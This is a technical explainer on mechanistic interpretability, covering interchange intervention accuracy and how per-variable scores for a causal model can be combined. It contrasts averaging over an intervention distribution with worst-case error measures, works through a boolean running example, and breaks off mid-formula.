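# Combining interchange intervention scores into one measure of fit for a causal model with several variables

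## Interchange interventions and the scores they produce

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Anyone with a copy of a network can inspect all its weights and activations (the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes an input), but there are far too many of them to make sense of directly. Researchers therefore often write down a short algorithm that does the same task in steps a person can follow, then run experiments to test whether the network goes through those steps too.

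Causal abstraction, the mathematical theory behind many of these experiments, states the conditions under which a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a complicated system. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, list weather patterns, human brains and neural networks among the systems it can be applied to. For neural networks, the standard experiment is the interchange intervention, which copies part of the network's internal state on one input into its run on another. Even an algorithm with a few variables leads to many such experiments, and so to many scores, and it is not obvious how to judge the whole algorithm from them.

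### High-level models and alignments

The algorithm is represented as a *high-level model*, a small causal model with named variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that sets its value from the values of other variables. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that takes three integers x, y and z and outputs their sum. One hypothesis is that the network adds x and y first, stores the result, and then adds z. The high-level model for this hypothesis has an intermediate variable S = x + y, another intermediate variable w that repeats z, and the output S + w. A network that added y and z first would give the same outputs, so evidence for one order over the other has to come from the activations.

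An *alignment* is an explicit guess about where the network keeps each variable. It assigns every high-level variable to a part of the network's activations, called the variable's *site*, and the sites of different variables do not overlap. The sites of the inputs and outputs are known, but researchers usually search over many candidate sites for the intermediate variables. A site can be a group of neurons or a set of directions in the space of activations. If sites are sets of directions, one neuron may contribute to several of them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which finds such directions by gradient descent.

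### Swapping a site

An *interchange intervention* uses two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. The researcher runs the network on the source and records the activations at the chosen site, then runs the network on the base, replacing the activations at that site with the recorded ones. The later layers compute from the replaced values. The same operation on the high-level model gives a prediction of the network's output.

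In the addition example, if the base is (1, 2, 3), the source is (4, 5, 6), and we swap the site of S, the high-level model replaces 1 + 2 with 4 + 5 and predicts 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12, it behaves as though the site holds the sum of the first two numbers. An output of 6, the ordinary answer for the base, would suggest that the site plays no part in the calculation. An output of 15, the ordinary answer for the source, would suggest that the site carries z as well.

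The base and source play different roles, so any two inputs give two experiments, one with each as the base. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), which studies a boolean task with three input variables, therefore scores each pair of inputs 0, 0.5 or 1.

An easier test would be to train a second, small model (a probe) to read the variable from the site's activations, but a network can hold information it never uses. In the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues constructed a network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role. A swap would show that the information is unused, because overwriting an unused site doesn't change the output.

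*Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that IIA uses only the high-level model's output under the intervention and does not directly compare its variables, mechanisms or causal graph with the network.

A network can get every answer right and still score low on IIA. The 2023 paper on alignment search gives an example, a network with two hidden units that computes the conjunction of two bits. The hidden units $h_1$ and $h_2$ hold the two input bits after a rotation by 20 degrees, and the network outputs "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. This gives the right answer on all four inputs. When the first bit is aligned with $h_1$, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), the high-level model replaces the 0 with a 1 and predicts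 "true". In the network, $h_1$ rises from −0.34 to 0.60 while $h_2$ stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, which is below the threshold, so the output remains "false". But if the researcher undoes the rotation and aligns the bits with the resulting directions, every swap gives the predicted output. A low IIA is therefore evidence against the combination of a high-level model and an alignment, and the same model may score higher with a better alignment.

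### Exact abstraction

When the network and the high-level model agree under every allowed intervention, the high-level model is an *exact abstraction* of the network under that alignment. (The usual technical term for abstraction through an alignment of this kind is "constructive abstraction".) Write $L$ for the network, $H$ for the high-level model, $x$ for an input, $i$ for an intervention on the network, and $\tau$ for the translation from network values to high-level values that comes with the alignment. In the version that Geiger and colleagues use for alignment search, the condition is

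$$\tau(L_i(x)) = H_{\tau(i)}(\tau(x))$$

for every $x$ and every $i$. On the left, one intervenes on the network and translates the result. On the right, one translates the input and the intervention first and then runs the high-level model. Both routes have to end in the same place.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, define abstraction relative to the interventions allowed at each level, so whether a model qualifies can depend on which ones are allowed. In one of their examples, the low-level model describes an object's velocity, height and mass, and the high-level model describes its energy. The high-level model fails their strong definition, which covers all high-level interventions, but it is a usable abstraction if interventions on mass are disallowed.

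For neural networks, researchers usually allow only interchange interventions. They could overwrite a site with any numbers, but most such numbers never occur there on any input, and nobody knows which high-level value they should represent. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, call the resulting condition "interchange abstraction". Their definition requires agreement for all disjoint sets of non-input variables, each set with its own source, so it includes swaps of several variables at once. Interchange abstraction is weaker than constructive abstraction because it covers only site values that some input produces.

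Trained networks seldom fully meet even this weaker condition. IIA quantifies partial success, so *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness, supported by the theory of approximate abstraction.

### One score for each set of variables

The definition of IIA does not specify which variables to swap. A *single-variable intervention* swaps the site of one high-level variable, and IIA over only the interventions on that variable is its *per-variable score*. *PLOT* (2026), a paper on locating variables inside networks, defines IIA this way. A *joint intervention* swaps several sites in the same run. The new values may all come from one source, or each from a different source.

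With k intermediate variables, there are $2^k$ possible sets of variables to swap. The empty set only tests whether the network gives the right answer on ordinary inputs. Each of the other $2^k - 1$ sets has its own IIA, so there are three scores for two variables, seven for three, and 1,023 for ten. Scoring each way the swapped variables can share sources separately raises the number for three variables from seven to fourteen.

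The number of individual experiments grows faster than the number of sets. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use a task called hierarchical equality, where the input is two pairs of shapes and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The high-level model has two intermediate variables, one for each pair, which record whether the pair matches. With three shapes and four positions, there are 81 inputs. This gives 81², or 6,561, interventions that fix either variable alone using a single source, and 81³, or 531,441, that fix both using two sources. The network was small enough to check every intervention, but researchers sample them for larger networks.

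### A running example

Suppose the task is to compute y = (A and B) or C, where A, B and C are independent fair bits. The high-level model has one variable for each bit and computes y from those variables.

The network in this example solves the task on all eight inputs. Swapping the site aligned with C makes the network behave exactly as if C had the source's value. The sites aligned with A and B have no effect on the output. The network must use A and B to get the right answers, but it carries them through other sites, so the alignment is right only about C. The sites aligned with A and B might still contain readable copies of those variables, which would explain why somebody picked them.

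Scoring it uses a randomly drawn base and, for each variable in the set, a source drawn randomly and independently. A′, B′ and C′ are the values that come from the sources.

Start with A alone. The high-level model puts A′ in place of A and predicts (A′ and B) or C. In the network the swap does nothing, so the output is still (A and B) or C. For these to differ, C has to be 0, because with C at 1 both outputs are 1 no matter what A is. B has to be 1, because with B at 0 the conjunction is 0 no matter what A is. And A′ has to differ from A. Each of these conditions holds half the time, independently of the others, so the outputs differ with probability

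$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{8}.$$

In the remaining seven cases out of eight, the high-level model predicts no change and the network shows none, which counts as agreement, so the per-variable score for A is 87.5%. A direct count of the 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of base and source confirms this. Two bases have B = 1 and C = 0, and each is paired with four sources that have the opposite value of A, which gives eight failures.

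Those eight are *output-changing interventions*, for which the high-level model predicts an output different from the base output. Geiger and colleagues called such pairs "impactful" in 2021 and singled them out to isolate the effect of the swap. The site for A fails all of its output-changing interventions and passes all the others.

B plays the same role in the formula as A, so its score is also 87.5%. For C, the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction every time, so the score is 100%.

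When we replace A and B together with A′ and B′, the high-level model predicts (A′ and B′) or C, while the network still gives (A and B) or C. The outputs differ only if C is 0, which happens half the time, and the two conjunctions differ. The conjunction of two fair bits is 1 with probability 1/4, so the two conjunctions differ with probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8. The outputs therefore differ with probability 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16, and the score is 81.25%.

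Adding C to A, B or AB does not change the score. Intervening at C's site works as intended, so C′ replaces C in both the network and the high-level model. C′, like C, is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the calculation is the same with C′ in place of C.

| Sites swapped | High-level model's output | Network's output | Chance that they differ | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (A′ and B) or C | (A and B) or C | 1/8 | 87.5% |
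| B | (A and B′) or C | (A and B) or C | 1/8 | 87.5% |
| C | (A and B) or C′ | (A and B) or C′ | 0 | 100% |
| A, B | (A′ and B′) or C | (A and B) or C | 3/16 | 81.25% |
| A, C | (A′ and B) or C′ | (A and B) or C′ | 1/8 | 87.5% |
| B, C | (A and B′) or C′ | (A and B) or C′ | 1/8 | 87.5% |
| A, B, C | (A′ and B′) or C′ | (A and B) or C′ | 3/16 | 81.25% |

Using one shared source for a joint intervention would give the same seven numbers, because the bits within a single input are independent. In tasks with correlated inputs, the numbers could differ.

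### From seven scores to a verdict

Researchers combine scores in practice. For example, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a single IIA of 81.25% for another small conjunction network, pooled over its two variables. The match with the AB score above is a coincidence. Six of the 32 single-variable interventions on that network fail, and a check of its weights shows that each variable accounts for three of the failures. Each variable therefore also scores 81.25%, and pooling makes no difference. Pooling does matter in the running example, where one variable has a perfect site and the other two have sites that do nothing. This leaves open what a researcher with all seven scores should conclude about the high-level model.

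One way to combine the scores is to average them by reporting the expected IIA under an *intervention distribution*, which specifies how often each input, source and set of swapped variables occurs. Another is to report the worst case, either the lowest score or the largest error over a stated set of variables or interventions. A third is to keep the scores separate and accept the model only if every variable passes on its own. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) similarly requires a researcher to verify the predicted behavior for all of the aligned representations before concluding that the high-level model abstracts the network.

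## The case for averaging over a stated distribution

A high-level model of a network is useful if it predicts what the network will do when part of its internal state changes. A natural way to grade such a model is to count how often its predictions are correct. That count depends on which changes the researcher tries and how often, so it means little unless the researcher reports both. People who favor averaging therefore have the researcher state an intervention distribution, and they define the model's fit as its expected score under that distribution.

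### Approximate abstraction as a single number

The general version of this idea is Definition 41 in the 2025 journal edition of *Causal Abstraction*. Exact abstraction either holds or fails, and Geiger and colleagues wanted a graded notion that would be more useful in practice. Their definition has three parts that the researcher must supply:

- a function Sim, which compares two complete states of the high-level model and returns a real number;
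- a probability distribution P over interventions, which describes the interventions one expects;
- a statistic S, such as the mean or the maximum, which turns the resulting spread of Sim values into one number.

Write $L_i$ for the state of the network after intervention $i$, $\tau$ for the translation of network states into high-level states, and $\omega$ for the translation of interventions. The degree of fit is

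$$S_{i \sim P}\big[\,\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(L_i),\; H_{\omega(i)}\big)\,\big].$$

If the number is above a cutoff η, the high-level model is an "η-approximate abstraction" of the network. The definition doesn't include a value for η. Choosing an input counts as part of the intervention here, since it fixes the values of the input variables.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with addition. The low-level model adds two whole numbers, and the high-level model can only add multiples of 10. Suppose the translation rounds every number down to a multiple of 10. For 17 and 25, the low-level sum is 42, which becomes 40, while the high-level model adds 10 and 20 and gets 30. If Sim is the absolute difference between the sums, the error is 10. The error is 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 45 add up to 10 or more,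 so if all pairs are equally likely, the expected error is 4.5. Somebody who relied on the high-level model for a thousand additions would be off by about 4,500 in total.

IIA is another case of the same definition. In Definition 48 of the paper, Sim is 1 if the network and the high-level model give the same output and 0 if they don't, and S is the expected value:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{out}(\tau(L_i)) = \mathrm{out}(H_{\omega(i)})\big]\Big].$$

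The expected value of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. IIA is therefore the probability that the two outputs agree for an intervention drawn from P, and it is a plain proportion only if P makes all interventions equally likely.

The score can depend heavily on P. Geiger and colleagues point out that if the base and all the sources are always the same input, IIA equals the network's ordinary accuracy. The network from the running example, which computes (A and B) or C but has dead sites for A and B, would score 100% under that distribution.

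### Published formulas for IIA

Papers that report "the" IIA of a model with several variables have used different distributions. To compare them, let $w_T$ be the probability that the sampling rule swaps exactly the set of variables $T$, and let $\mathrm{IIA}_T$ be the score on those interventions. Then

$$\mathrm{IIA}_P = \sum_T w_T \,\mathrm{IIA}_T ,$$

and each way of combining the scores is a choice of weights.

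The formula in the 2022 paper on inducing causal structure covers one variable. Geiger and colleagues remove every other intermediate variable from the high-level model, run all ordered pairs of base and source, and take the proportion that agree. But their worked example, the small conjunction network, has two variables. Its single score of 81.25% pools them with equal weight, a step that isn't in the formula.

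In their paper on distributed alignment search, Geiger and colleagues define interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with all k variables swapped at once, each from its own source, and average over every combination of one base and k sources. This puts all the weight on the full set of variables and none on smaller sets. They call a model that scores α on this measure an "α-on-average" approximate abstraction. They describe their experiments as using examples with one or more sources and a choice of target variables, so they may have sampled more varied interventions than the formula covers.

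Pooling single swaps and swapping everything at once measure different things, but both formulas happen to give 81.25% for the conjunction network, so that example can't reveal the difference. The network's output depends on the sum of two hidden units. A single swap adds one unit's value on the source to the other's value on the base, and a joint swap adds values from two sources. Either way, the network combines values from two independently chosen inputs, and three of the 16 combinations give the wrong answer.

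A third approach scores each variable separately and doesn't combine the scores. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) adapts the 2022 formula and defines IIA for each high-level variable over all pairs of base and source. Under this definition, an alignment is perfect if it scores 1 on every variable.

For each variable, *PLOT* (2026) uses one test set of pairs in which the source changes the variable's value and another in which it doesn't. Its headline accuracy is the mean over all 2m test sets, where m is the number of variables. *PLOT* criticizes earlier work, including the alignment-search paper, for mixing the two kinds of pair, because a method that has found nothing can score very well on a test set where most pairs don't change the variable's value.

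The running example shows how far these rules can diverge on one network.

| Source of the rule | Variables swapped | Score on the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | One, with a separate score for each | 87.5%, 87.5% and 100% |
| Geiger and colleagues, conjunction network | One, pooled over variables | 91.7% |
| *PLOT* | One, with changing and unchanging pairs weighted equally | 91.7% |
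| Geiger and colleagues, alignment search | All, each from its own source | 81.25% |

The second and third rows match because the bits are fair. A random source changes A half the time, which is the proportion *PLOT* imposes. The dead site for A scores 75% on the changing pairs and 100% on the others. If A were 1 on 90% of inputs, a random pair would change it only 18% of the time, and the dead site's score would rise from 87.5% to 95.5% on random pairs but stay at 87.5% under *PLOT*'s rule.

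### What MIB averages

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for interpretability methods on language models. Half of the benchmark tests methods that look for a given causal variable in a network's activations. Many later papers compare their results with those in *MIB*, so it matters what its scores are averaged over.

The basic score is IIA for one variable on one counterfactual dataset, which is a fixed list of base and source pairs. At each layer, Mueller and colleagues try a few positions in the text and keep the one with the highest score. For each method and variable, they report the mean over counterfactual datasets and layers, with the result for the best layer in parentheses. They do not average over variables, but report each in its own column.

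In the multiple-choice task, for example, the high-level model first computes the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. With the language model Gemma-2 2B, distributed alignment search scored 77 (93) for the position and 95 (97) for the letter. The mean of 77 and 95 is 86, but the benchmark does not include this average.

MIB averages scores over datasets, which is averaging over interventions as in Definition 48, and over layers, which is averaging over alignments because each layer is a different candidate site. The mean over layers can therefore be low even if the alignment at one layer is excellent. When Mueller and colleagues swapped the whole activation vector in the multiple-choice task, the score for the letter was 61 on average and 100 at the best layer. The layer mean is useful for comparing search methods, but judging one high-level model under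 one alignment requires the score at the chosen layer.

The makeup of the datasets sets further weights inside each column:

- In the multiple-choice task, the source changes the position of the answer, the letters, or both. When it changes both, the two variables lead to different predictions. Swapping the position should produce the base's letter at the source's position, and swapping the letter should produce the source's letter.
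- In two-digit addition, the variable is the carried 1. Half of the pairs are random, and about half of those require a different output. The other half are chosen so that the output must always change. About three quarters of the interventions are therefore output-changing, and a site with no effect would score about 25%.
- In a task about the country, continent and language of cities, half of the base prompts ask about the attribute that the researcher swaps. A site with no effect would get about half of the interventions right. So would a site that carried all three attributes at once, because it would also change the answers that should stay the same.

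Mueller and colleagues also drop every example where the language model gets the base or source input wrong. The scores therefore describe the language model only on inputs it handles correctly.

One task uses a different Sim. The language model must choose the correct one of two names to complete a sentence, and the high-level model predicts the difference between the language model's raw scores for the two names. Because this prediction is a number, the benchmark reports mean squared error, where lower is better, instead of IIA. Mean squared error is still an expected value in the sense of Definition 41.

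A competition held later in 2025 invited outside teams to submit methods to MIB. It again scored each variable separately, by how often swapping it changed the network's behavior as expected (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

### How a sampling rule sets the weights

Researchers seldom write down the weights $w_T$. They write a sampling rule, and the weights follow from it, sometimes with surprising results.

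A common rule is to flip a coin for each variable and swap it with probability p. Asiaee gives this as a typical choice. Under this rule, a particular set of t variables out of k comes up with probability $p^t(1-p)^{k-t}$. The chance that a given variable is the only one swapped is therefore

$$p(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

With ten variables and fair coins, this is $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. In 10,000 interventions, a researcher would expect about ten to test a given variable alone. Between three and seven variables change in 89% of the draws. The result is almost entirely a score for large joint interventions, even though the rule treats all 1,024 sets equally.

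Lowering p helps only up to a point, because the chance of swapping a given variable alone is highest when p = 1/k. For ten variables this means p = 0.1, which gives each variable a 3.9% chance of being swapped alone, or 39% across all ten. But 35% of the draws then swap no variables, and those draws only test whether the network gets ordinary inputs right.

The running example has only three variables, so the effects are milder, but the rule still matters. Three reasonable ways of treating everything equally give three answers:

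| Rule | Calculation | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each variable, swapped alone | (87.5 + 87.5 + 100) / 3 | 91.7% |
| Equal weight for each of the seven sets | 612.5 / 7 | 87.5% |
| A fair coin for each variable, including the empty swap | (612.5 + 100) / 8 | 89.1% |

The 612.5 is the sum of the seven scores from the previous section, and the extra 100 is the network's perfect score when nothing changes. With a cutoff of 90%, the high-level model would pass under the first rule and fail under the other two.

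### Why average

The strongest reason to average is that the result measures what a user of the high-level model would care about. Suppose an engineer will rely on the high-level model to predict the effects of editing a network's internal variables. If P reflects how often each kind of edit will come up, then IIA is the share of predictions that will be right. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the expected harm is proportional to 1 − IIA. If some are worse than others, the engineer can weight them accordingly in Sim. A rare failure should then count for little, because it will rarely do any harm. Geiger and colleagues argue similarly in the 2022 paper that the higher IIA is, the more justified we are in reasoning about the high-level model in place of the network.

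An average also has one correct value once a researcher has stated the inputs, the interventions and the score. Anyone with the network can estimate that value, so researchers can compare methods across papers. MIB fixes which source goes with which base for this reason, so *Programmable Semantic Interventions* could compare a new method with the benchmark's published results. On the task about cities, the new method scored below distributed alignment search in every case and above the other published methods in all but one. If each paper had chosen its own pairs, a difference in scores could have come from the pairs rather than the methods.

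The average is also stable. One failure among the 531,441 two-source interventions in the hierarchical equality task lowers it by less than 0.0002 percentage points. Researchers who choose similar distributions will also get similar scores, because if two distributions never differ by more than ε in the probability they give to any set of interventions, their IIAs differ by at most ε.

A perfect average can still show that a model is perfect. If there are finitely many allowed interventions and P gives some weight to each, the average is 100% only if the network agrees with the high-level model on every one. The high-level model then meets the strictest standard and would pass under every other rule too, so the choice of rule can affect the verdict only for imperfect models. This guarantee depends on P covering every allowed intervention. The distribution that always reuses the base as its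 own source is a poor test because it leaves out every intervention whose source differs from the base.

Finally, because the combined score is a weighted sum, a reader who has the seven scores for the running example can recompute it with different weights without running the network again. The combined score alone isn't enough to do this, which is a reason to publish the separate scores as well.

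### The distribution is a choice

The obvious objection is that nothing about the network determines P. The engineer in the example above can estimate how often each edit will come up, but many researchers want to know how a network works and have no edits in mind. They have no natural frequency to measure, because interchange interventions don't happen when a network runs normally. Requiring P to be uniform doesn't determine it either, since the three uniform rules above gave three different scores.

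The coin-flip rule makes the problem easy to see in the running example. Only the sites for A and B can cause failures. Exactly one of them changes with probability 2p(1 − p), and the outputs then differ 1/8 of the time. Both change with probability p², and the outputs then differ 3/16 of the time. The total failure rate is

$$\frac{2p(1-p)}{8} + \frac{3p^2}{16} = \frac{p}{4} - \frac{p^2}{16}.$$

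The score is 97.6% for p = 0.1, 89.1% for p = 0.5 and 81.25% for p = 1. A researcher can bring it as close to 100% as they like by making p small enough, even though two of the three sites do nothing. They could try several values of p and publish only the one with the highest score, without saying anything false about the experiment.

Because of this dependence, Asiaee (2026) argues that researchers should declare the distribution they use. He treats a score as an estimate of an expectation over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. Changing p therefore changes what a high score claims, from fit under mild interventions at p = 0.1 to fit under much more severe ones at p = 0.5. His checklist for papers includes both distributions, the quantity being averaged, and the uncertainty of the estimate. He also recommends reporting results for a small family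 of distributions, such as a weak and a strong one. Researchers can still search for failures, as long as they reweight the results so that the main score refers to the distribution they declared.

Declaring the distribution guards against researchers picking p after seeing the results, especially if done before the experiment. It also lets readers reject a score that rests on interventions they don't care about. It doesn't establish which distribution matters, and Asiaee doesn't claim that it does. He distinguishes estimating a quantity reliably from determining whether the high-level model captures the network's causal structure, and offers his method only for the first.

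Varying the distribution is a stronger test, because if a model scores well under both weak and strong interventions, its score isn't due to a favorable choice of p. But the researcher then has several averages and again needs a way to combine them. Averaging them would create another distribution, whose weights are open to the same objection. The alternative is to require a high score under every distribution in the family, which means judging the high-level model by its lowest average.

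## The case for the worst case

The lowest average over a family of distributions depends on which distributions the family includes. If the family includes every distribution over the allowed interventions, one of them puts all its weight on the intervention where the high-level model does worst, so the lowest average is the score on that intervention. A researcher who uses this score no longer has to choose a distribution.

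A more direct argument leads to the same rule. A causal model makes a prediction for every allowed intervention, including those nobody expects to carry out, and exact abstraction requires all of these predictions to be right. We can measure how far a high-level model falls short of that standard by the smallest tolerance within which all its predictions hold, which is the size of its largest error.

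### The largest error, and three softer versions

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) worked this view out in detail in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*. Their example is a climate model that reduces wind speeds and sea surface temperatures across the equatorial Pacific to one variable each, with El Niño as one state of the temperature variable. This high-level model predicts the effect of wind on temperature only roughly, and they wanted to quantify the error.

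They start from a metric $d$, a measure of how far apart two high-level states are. The researcher chooses it, and can give a variable no weight if errors about it don't matter. They first compare two models that have the same variables and differ only in their equations, taking the largest distance between their predictions over all allowed interventions and all inputs (Definition 3.1). Definition 3.2 extends this to a low-level and a high-level model:

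$$\max_{i}\;\max_{x}\; d\big(\tau(L_i(x)),\; H_{\omega(i)}(\tau(x))\big).$$

The full definition also uses the most favorable translation of the inputs, but for neural networks the researcher already knows how the inputs correspond. The result is 0 if and only if the high-level model is an exact abstraction.

In the rounding example from the previous section, the high-level model's sum of two numbers is off by 10 whenever their last digits add up to 10 or more, so its largest error is 10. The largest error is a suitable measure for a user who cannot tolerate a single bad prediction, but it would still be 10 if only one pair of numbers in a million produced an error.

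The next version takes the probability of each input into account (Definition 4.1 for models with the same variables, 4.4 for abstractions). It averages the error over inputs for each intervention, then takes the worst intervention:

$$\max_{i}\;\sum_{x} \Pr(x)\; d\big(\tau(L_i(x)),\; H_{\omega(i)}(\tau(x))\big).$$

Setting the first number to one that ends in 9 causes an error for nine of the ten possible last digits of the second number. The expected error is 9, and no other intervention has a higher one. This version protects someone who will make the same intervention on many inputs. It weights an unusual input by its probability, but good results on other interventions cannot make up for a bad result on one.

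An expected error doesn't distinguish between frequent small errors and rare large ones. A prediction that is always off by 1 has the same expected error as one that is off by 100 on 1% of inputs and exact on the rest. Definition 4.2 therefore replaces the expected error with the probability that the error is at least some threshold β, again for the worst intervention. With β at 50, the first prediction scores 0 and the second scores 1%. In the rounding example, the probability of an error of 5 or more is up to 0.9. This version is for users who can tolerate small errors but need to know how often a serious one can occur.

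### Rare ways of carrying out an intervention

Beckers and colleagues raise an objection to their own definitions. Scientists often use an abstraction precisely because it leaves out rare low-level cases, as when they apply the ideal gas law only to gases in equilibrium. Similarly, someone who sets a room's temperature to 70°F doesn't have in mind superheating one corner and freezing the rest so that the average comes out right. But a maximum over low-level interventions includes that way of setting the temperature, and it could determine the whole score.

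Their reply is to add a distribution over the ways of carrying out each high-level intervention. If the heater has a fan that circulates the air, fairly even temperatures get most of the weight. Definition 4.8 averages over inputs and over these low-level interventions, and takes the maximum only over high-level interventions $j$:

$$\max_{j}\;\sum_{x}\Pr(x)\sum_{i:\,\omega(i)=j}\Pr(i \mid j)\; d\big(\tau(L_i(x)),\; H_{j}(\tau(x))\big).$$

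In the rounding example, setting the high-level number to 10 can mean setting the low-level number to anything from 10 to 19. If these are equally likely, the expected error is 4.5 for every high-level value, so the worst case now equals the plain average.

In a neural network, a researcher carries out a high-level intervention by choosing a source. In the network that adds x, y and z, the sources (4, 5, 6) and (2, 7, 1) both set S = x + y to 9. Definition 4.8 averages the results over all sources with the same sum and takes the worst average as the score. A failure for one unusual pair of numbers therefore hardly changes the score, but if the intervention fails whenever S is 9, that failure counts in full, even if sums of 9 are rare.

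This handles highly unusual implementations well, but the researcher has to supply a distribution again, which removes some of the worst case's appeal. It also doesn't address high-level interventions that are themselves rare or pointless, which researchers can only drop from the allowed set. Beckers and colleagues permit this, and give an example of an intervention that may not make sense, changing the temperature of a gas while holding its pressure and volume constant.

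### Choosing actions and simplifying in steps

The previous section's argument for averaging applies to an engineer who knows how often each kind of edit to a network will come up. But engineers may also use the high-level model to decide which edit to make. Suppose an engineer ranks 100 possible edits by their predicted benefit, and the high-level model's predictions are accurate for 99 of them but far too optimistic for the last. The average error is small, yet the bad edit may well rank first. The frequency of each edit now depends on the high-level model's errors, so nobody can specify it in advance.

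A bound on the largest error avoids this problem. In *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits*, Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues (2024) study a decision-maker who repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards and has causal models at two levels of detail. They prove that an action's expected reward in the low-level model differs from that of its high-level counterpart by at most $e + s$, where $e$ is the largest disagreement between the models' reward distributions over all the actions, and $s$ is the largest change from translating the rewards themselves. Choosing the action with the best high-level prediction therefore loses at most $2(e+s)$ in expected reward, because the chosen action can be overrated by at most $e+s$ and the best one underrated by at most the same amount. A small average error does not give this guarantee.

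Worst-case errors also give a bound on the total error when a researcher simplifies a model in several steps. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, prove that if one step has error $e_1$ and the next has error $e_2$, the combined simplification has an error of at most $e_1 + e_2$. A bound on the average error would not guarantee this, because the second step may rely heavily on interventions that were rare in the first.

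Rischel and Weichwald's result also depends on how one compares distributions. They describe a model of a room with two air conditioners, which is simplified in two steps that each remove the influence of one air conditioner. Under Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how one distribution differs from another, the steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39 for one intervention, but the combined error is 1.52, which is more than their sum. Rischel and Weichwald therefore use the Jensen–Shannon distance. If a coin flip decides which of two distributions a sample comes from, the square of this distance is the amount of information the sample gives about the result of the flip. By this measure, the steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the combined error is 0.37, which is less than their sum.

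With the Jensen–Shannon distance, researchers also don't have to choose a metric on high-level states. Rischel and Weichwald consider that choice an unnatural demand, arguing that it forces people to decide how important their newly invented variables are before they know whether the abstraction is any good. But the Jensen–Shannon distance ignores the size of an error, so certain predictions of 5 and 6 are as far apart as certain predictions of 5 and 500. Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues needed to bound differences in expected reward, so they replaced it with a Wasserstein distance, which takes size into account.

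### Interventional consistency error

Rischel and Weichwald's error is the largest Jensen–Shannon distance over all sets of high-level variables that one could fix. Later papers call a closely related quantity the *interventional consistency error* and credit the idea to an earlier thesis by Rischel. To compute it, a researcher chooses some high-level variables to fix and others to observe, then compares two distributions. The first comes from intervening on the low-level model and translating the result, and the second from translating the intervention and running the high-level model. The error is the largest distance between the two over a chosen set of such comparisons.

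*Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2022) gives an example about smoking and cancer. In the low-level model, the probability of cancer is 12% if an intervention prevents smoking and 62% if it imposes smoking. The high-level model predicts 20% and 70%. Both predictions are 8 percentage points too high, but the Jensen–Shannon distance is about 0.077 for the first intervention and 0.060 for the second, because a change from 12% to 20% is easier to detect. The interventional consistency error is the larger of these distances, 0.077.

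The measure compares distributions, whereas IIA compares outputs one input at a time. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of two fair bits, A and B, is 1, and the site aligned with A does nothing. If a researcher sets A to 1, the high-level model outputs 1 on half of the inputs. The swap has no effect on the network, which also outputs 1 on half of the inputs, but often on different ones. The distance between the two output distributions is 0, while the IIA is 50%. Fixing B at the same time would expose the problem. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) acknowledge in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* that agreement between distributions doesn't guarantee the same outcome for each individual.

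Zennaro and colleagues call the set of comparisons the *assessment set*, and they list the maximum, the mean and the weighted average as options for combining errors. One of their experiments shows that a larger assessment set isn't always better. They wanted to predict how three levels of an environmental factor affect the probability of lung cancer. The target probabilities, taken from the high-level model, were 0.445, 0.555 and 0.655. Using a variant of the interventional consistency error, they first selected the abstraction with the smallest worst-case error over all causal interventions. Its probabilities were 0.194, 0.271 and 0.438, about 0.25 from the target on average. When they used a small set chosen for this question, the probabilities were 0.557, 0.730 and 0.806, about 0.15 from the target. The abstraction chosen on the larger set was a compromise among many interventions, most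 of them irrelevant to the question. The worst-case rule doesn't require weighting the interventions, but someone still has to decide which ones to include.

### Worst case over inputs, average over interventions

A researcher can also take the worst case over interventions and average over *environments*, or the reverse. An environment is the distribution of the outside factors that feed into a causal model, which for a neural network corresponds to the distribution of inputs. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) uses one operator to combine errors over interventions and another to combine them over environments, and either can be a maximum or an expected value. In earlier work on learning abstractions, some researchers took the maximum over interventions and others the expected value, but they all kept the environment fixed.

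Their method, DiRoCA, learns a linear map $T$ from low-level to high-level states by solving

$$\min_{T}\;\sup_{\rho \,\in\, B_\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{i \sim q}\big[\,e_T(\rho, i)\,\big],$$

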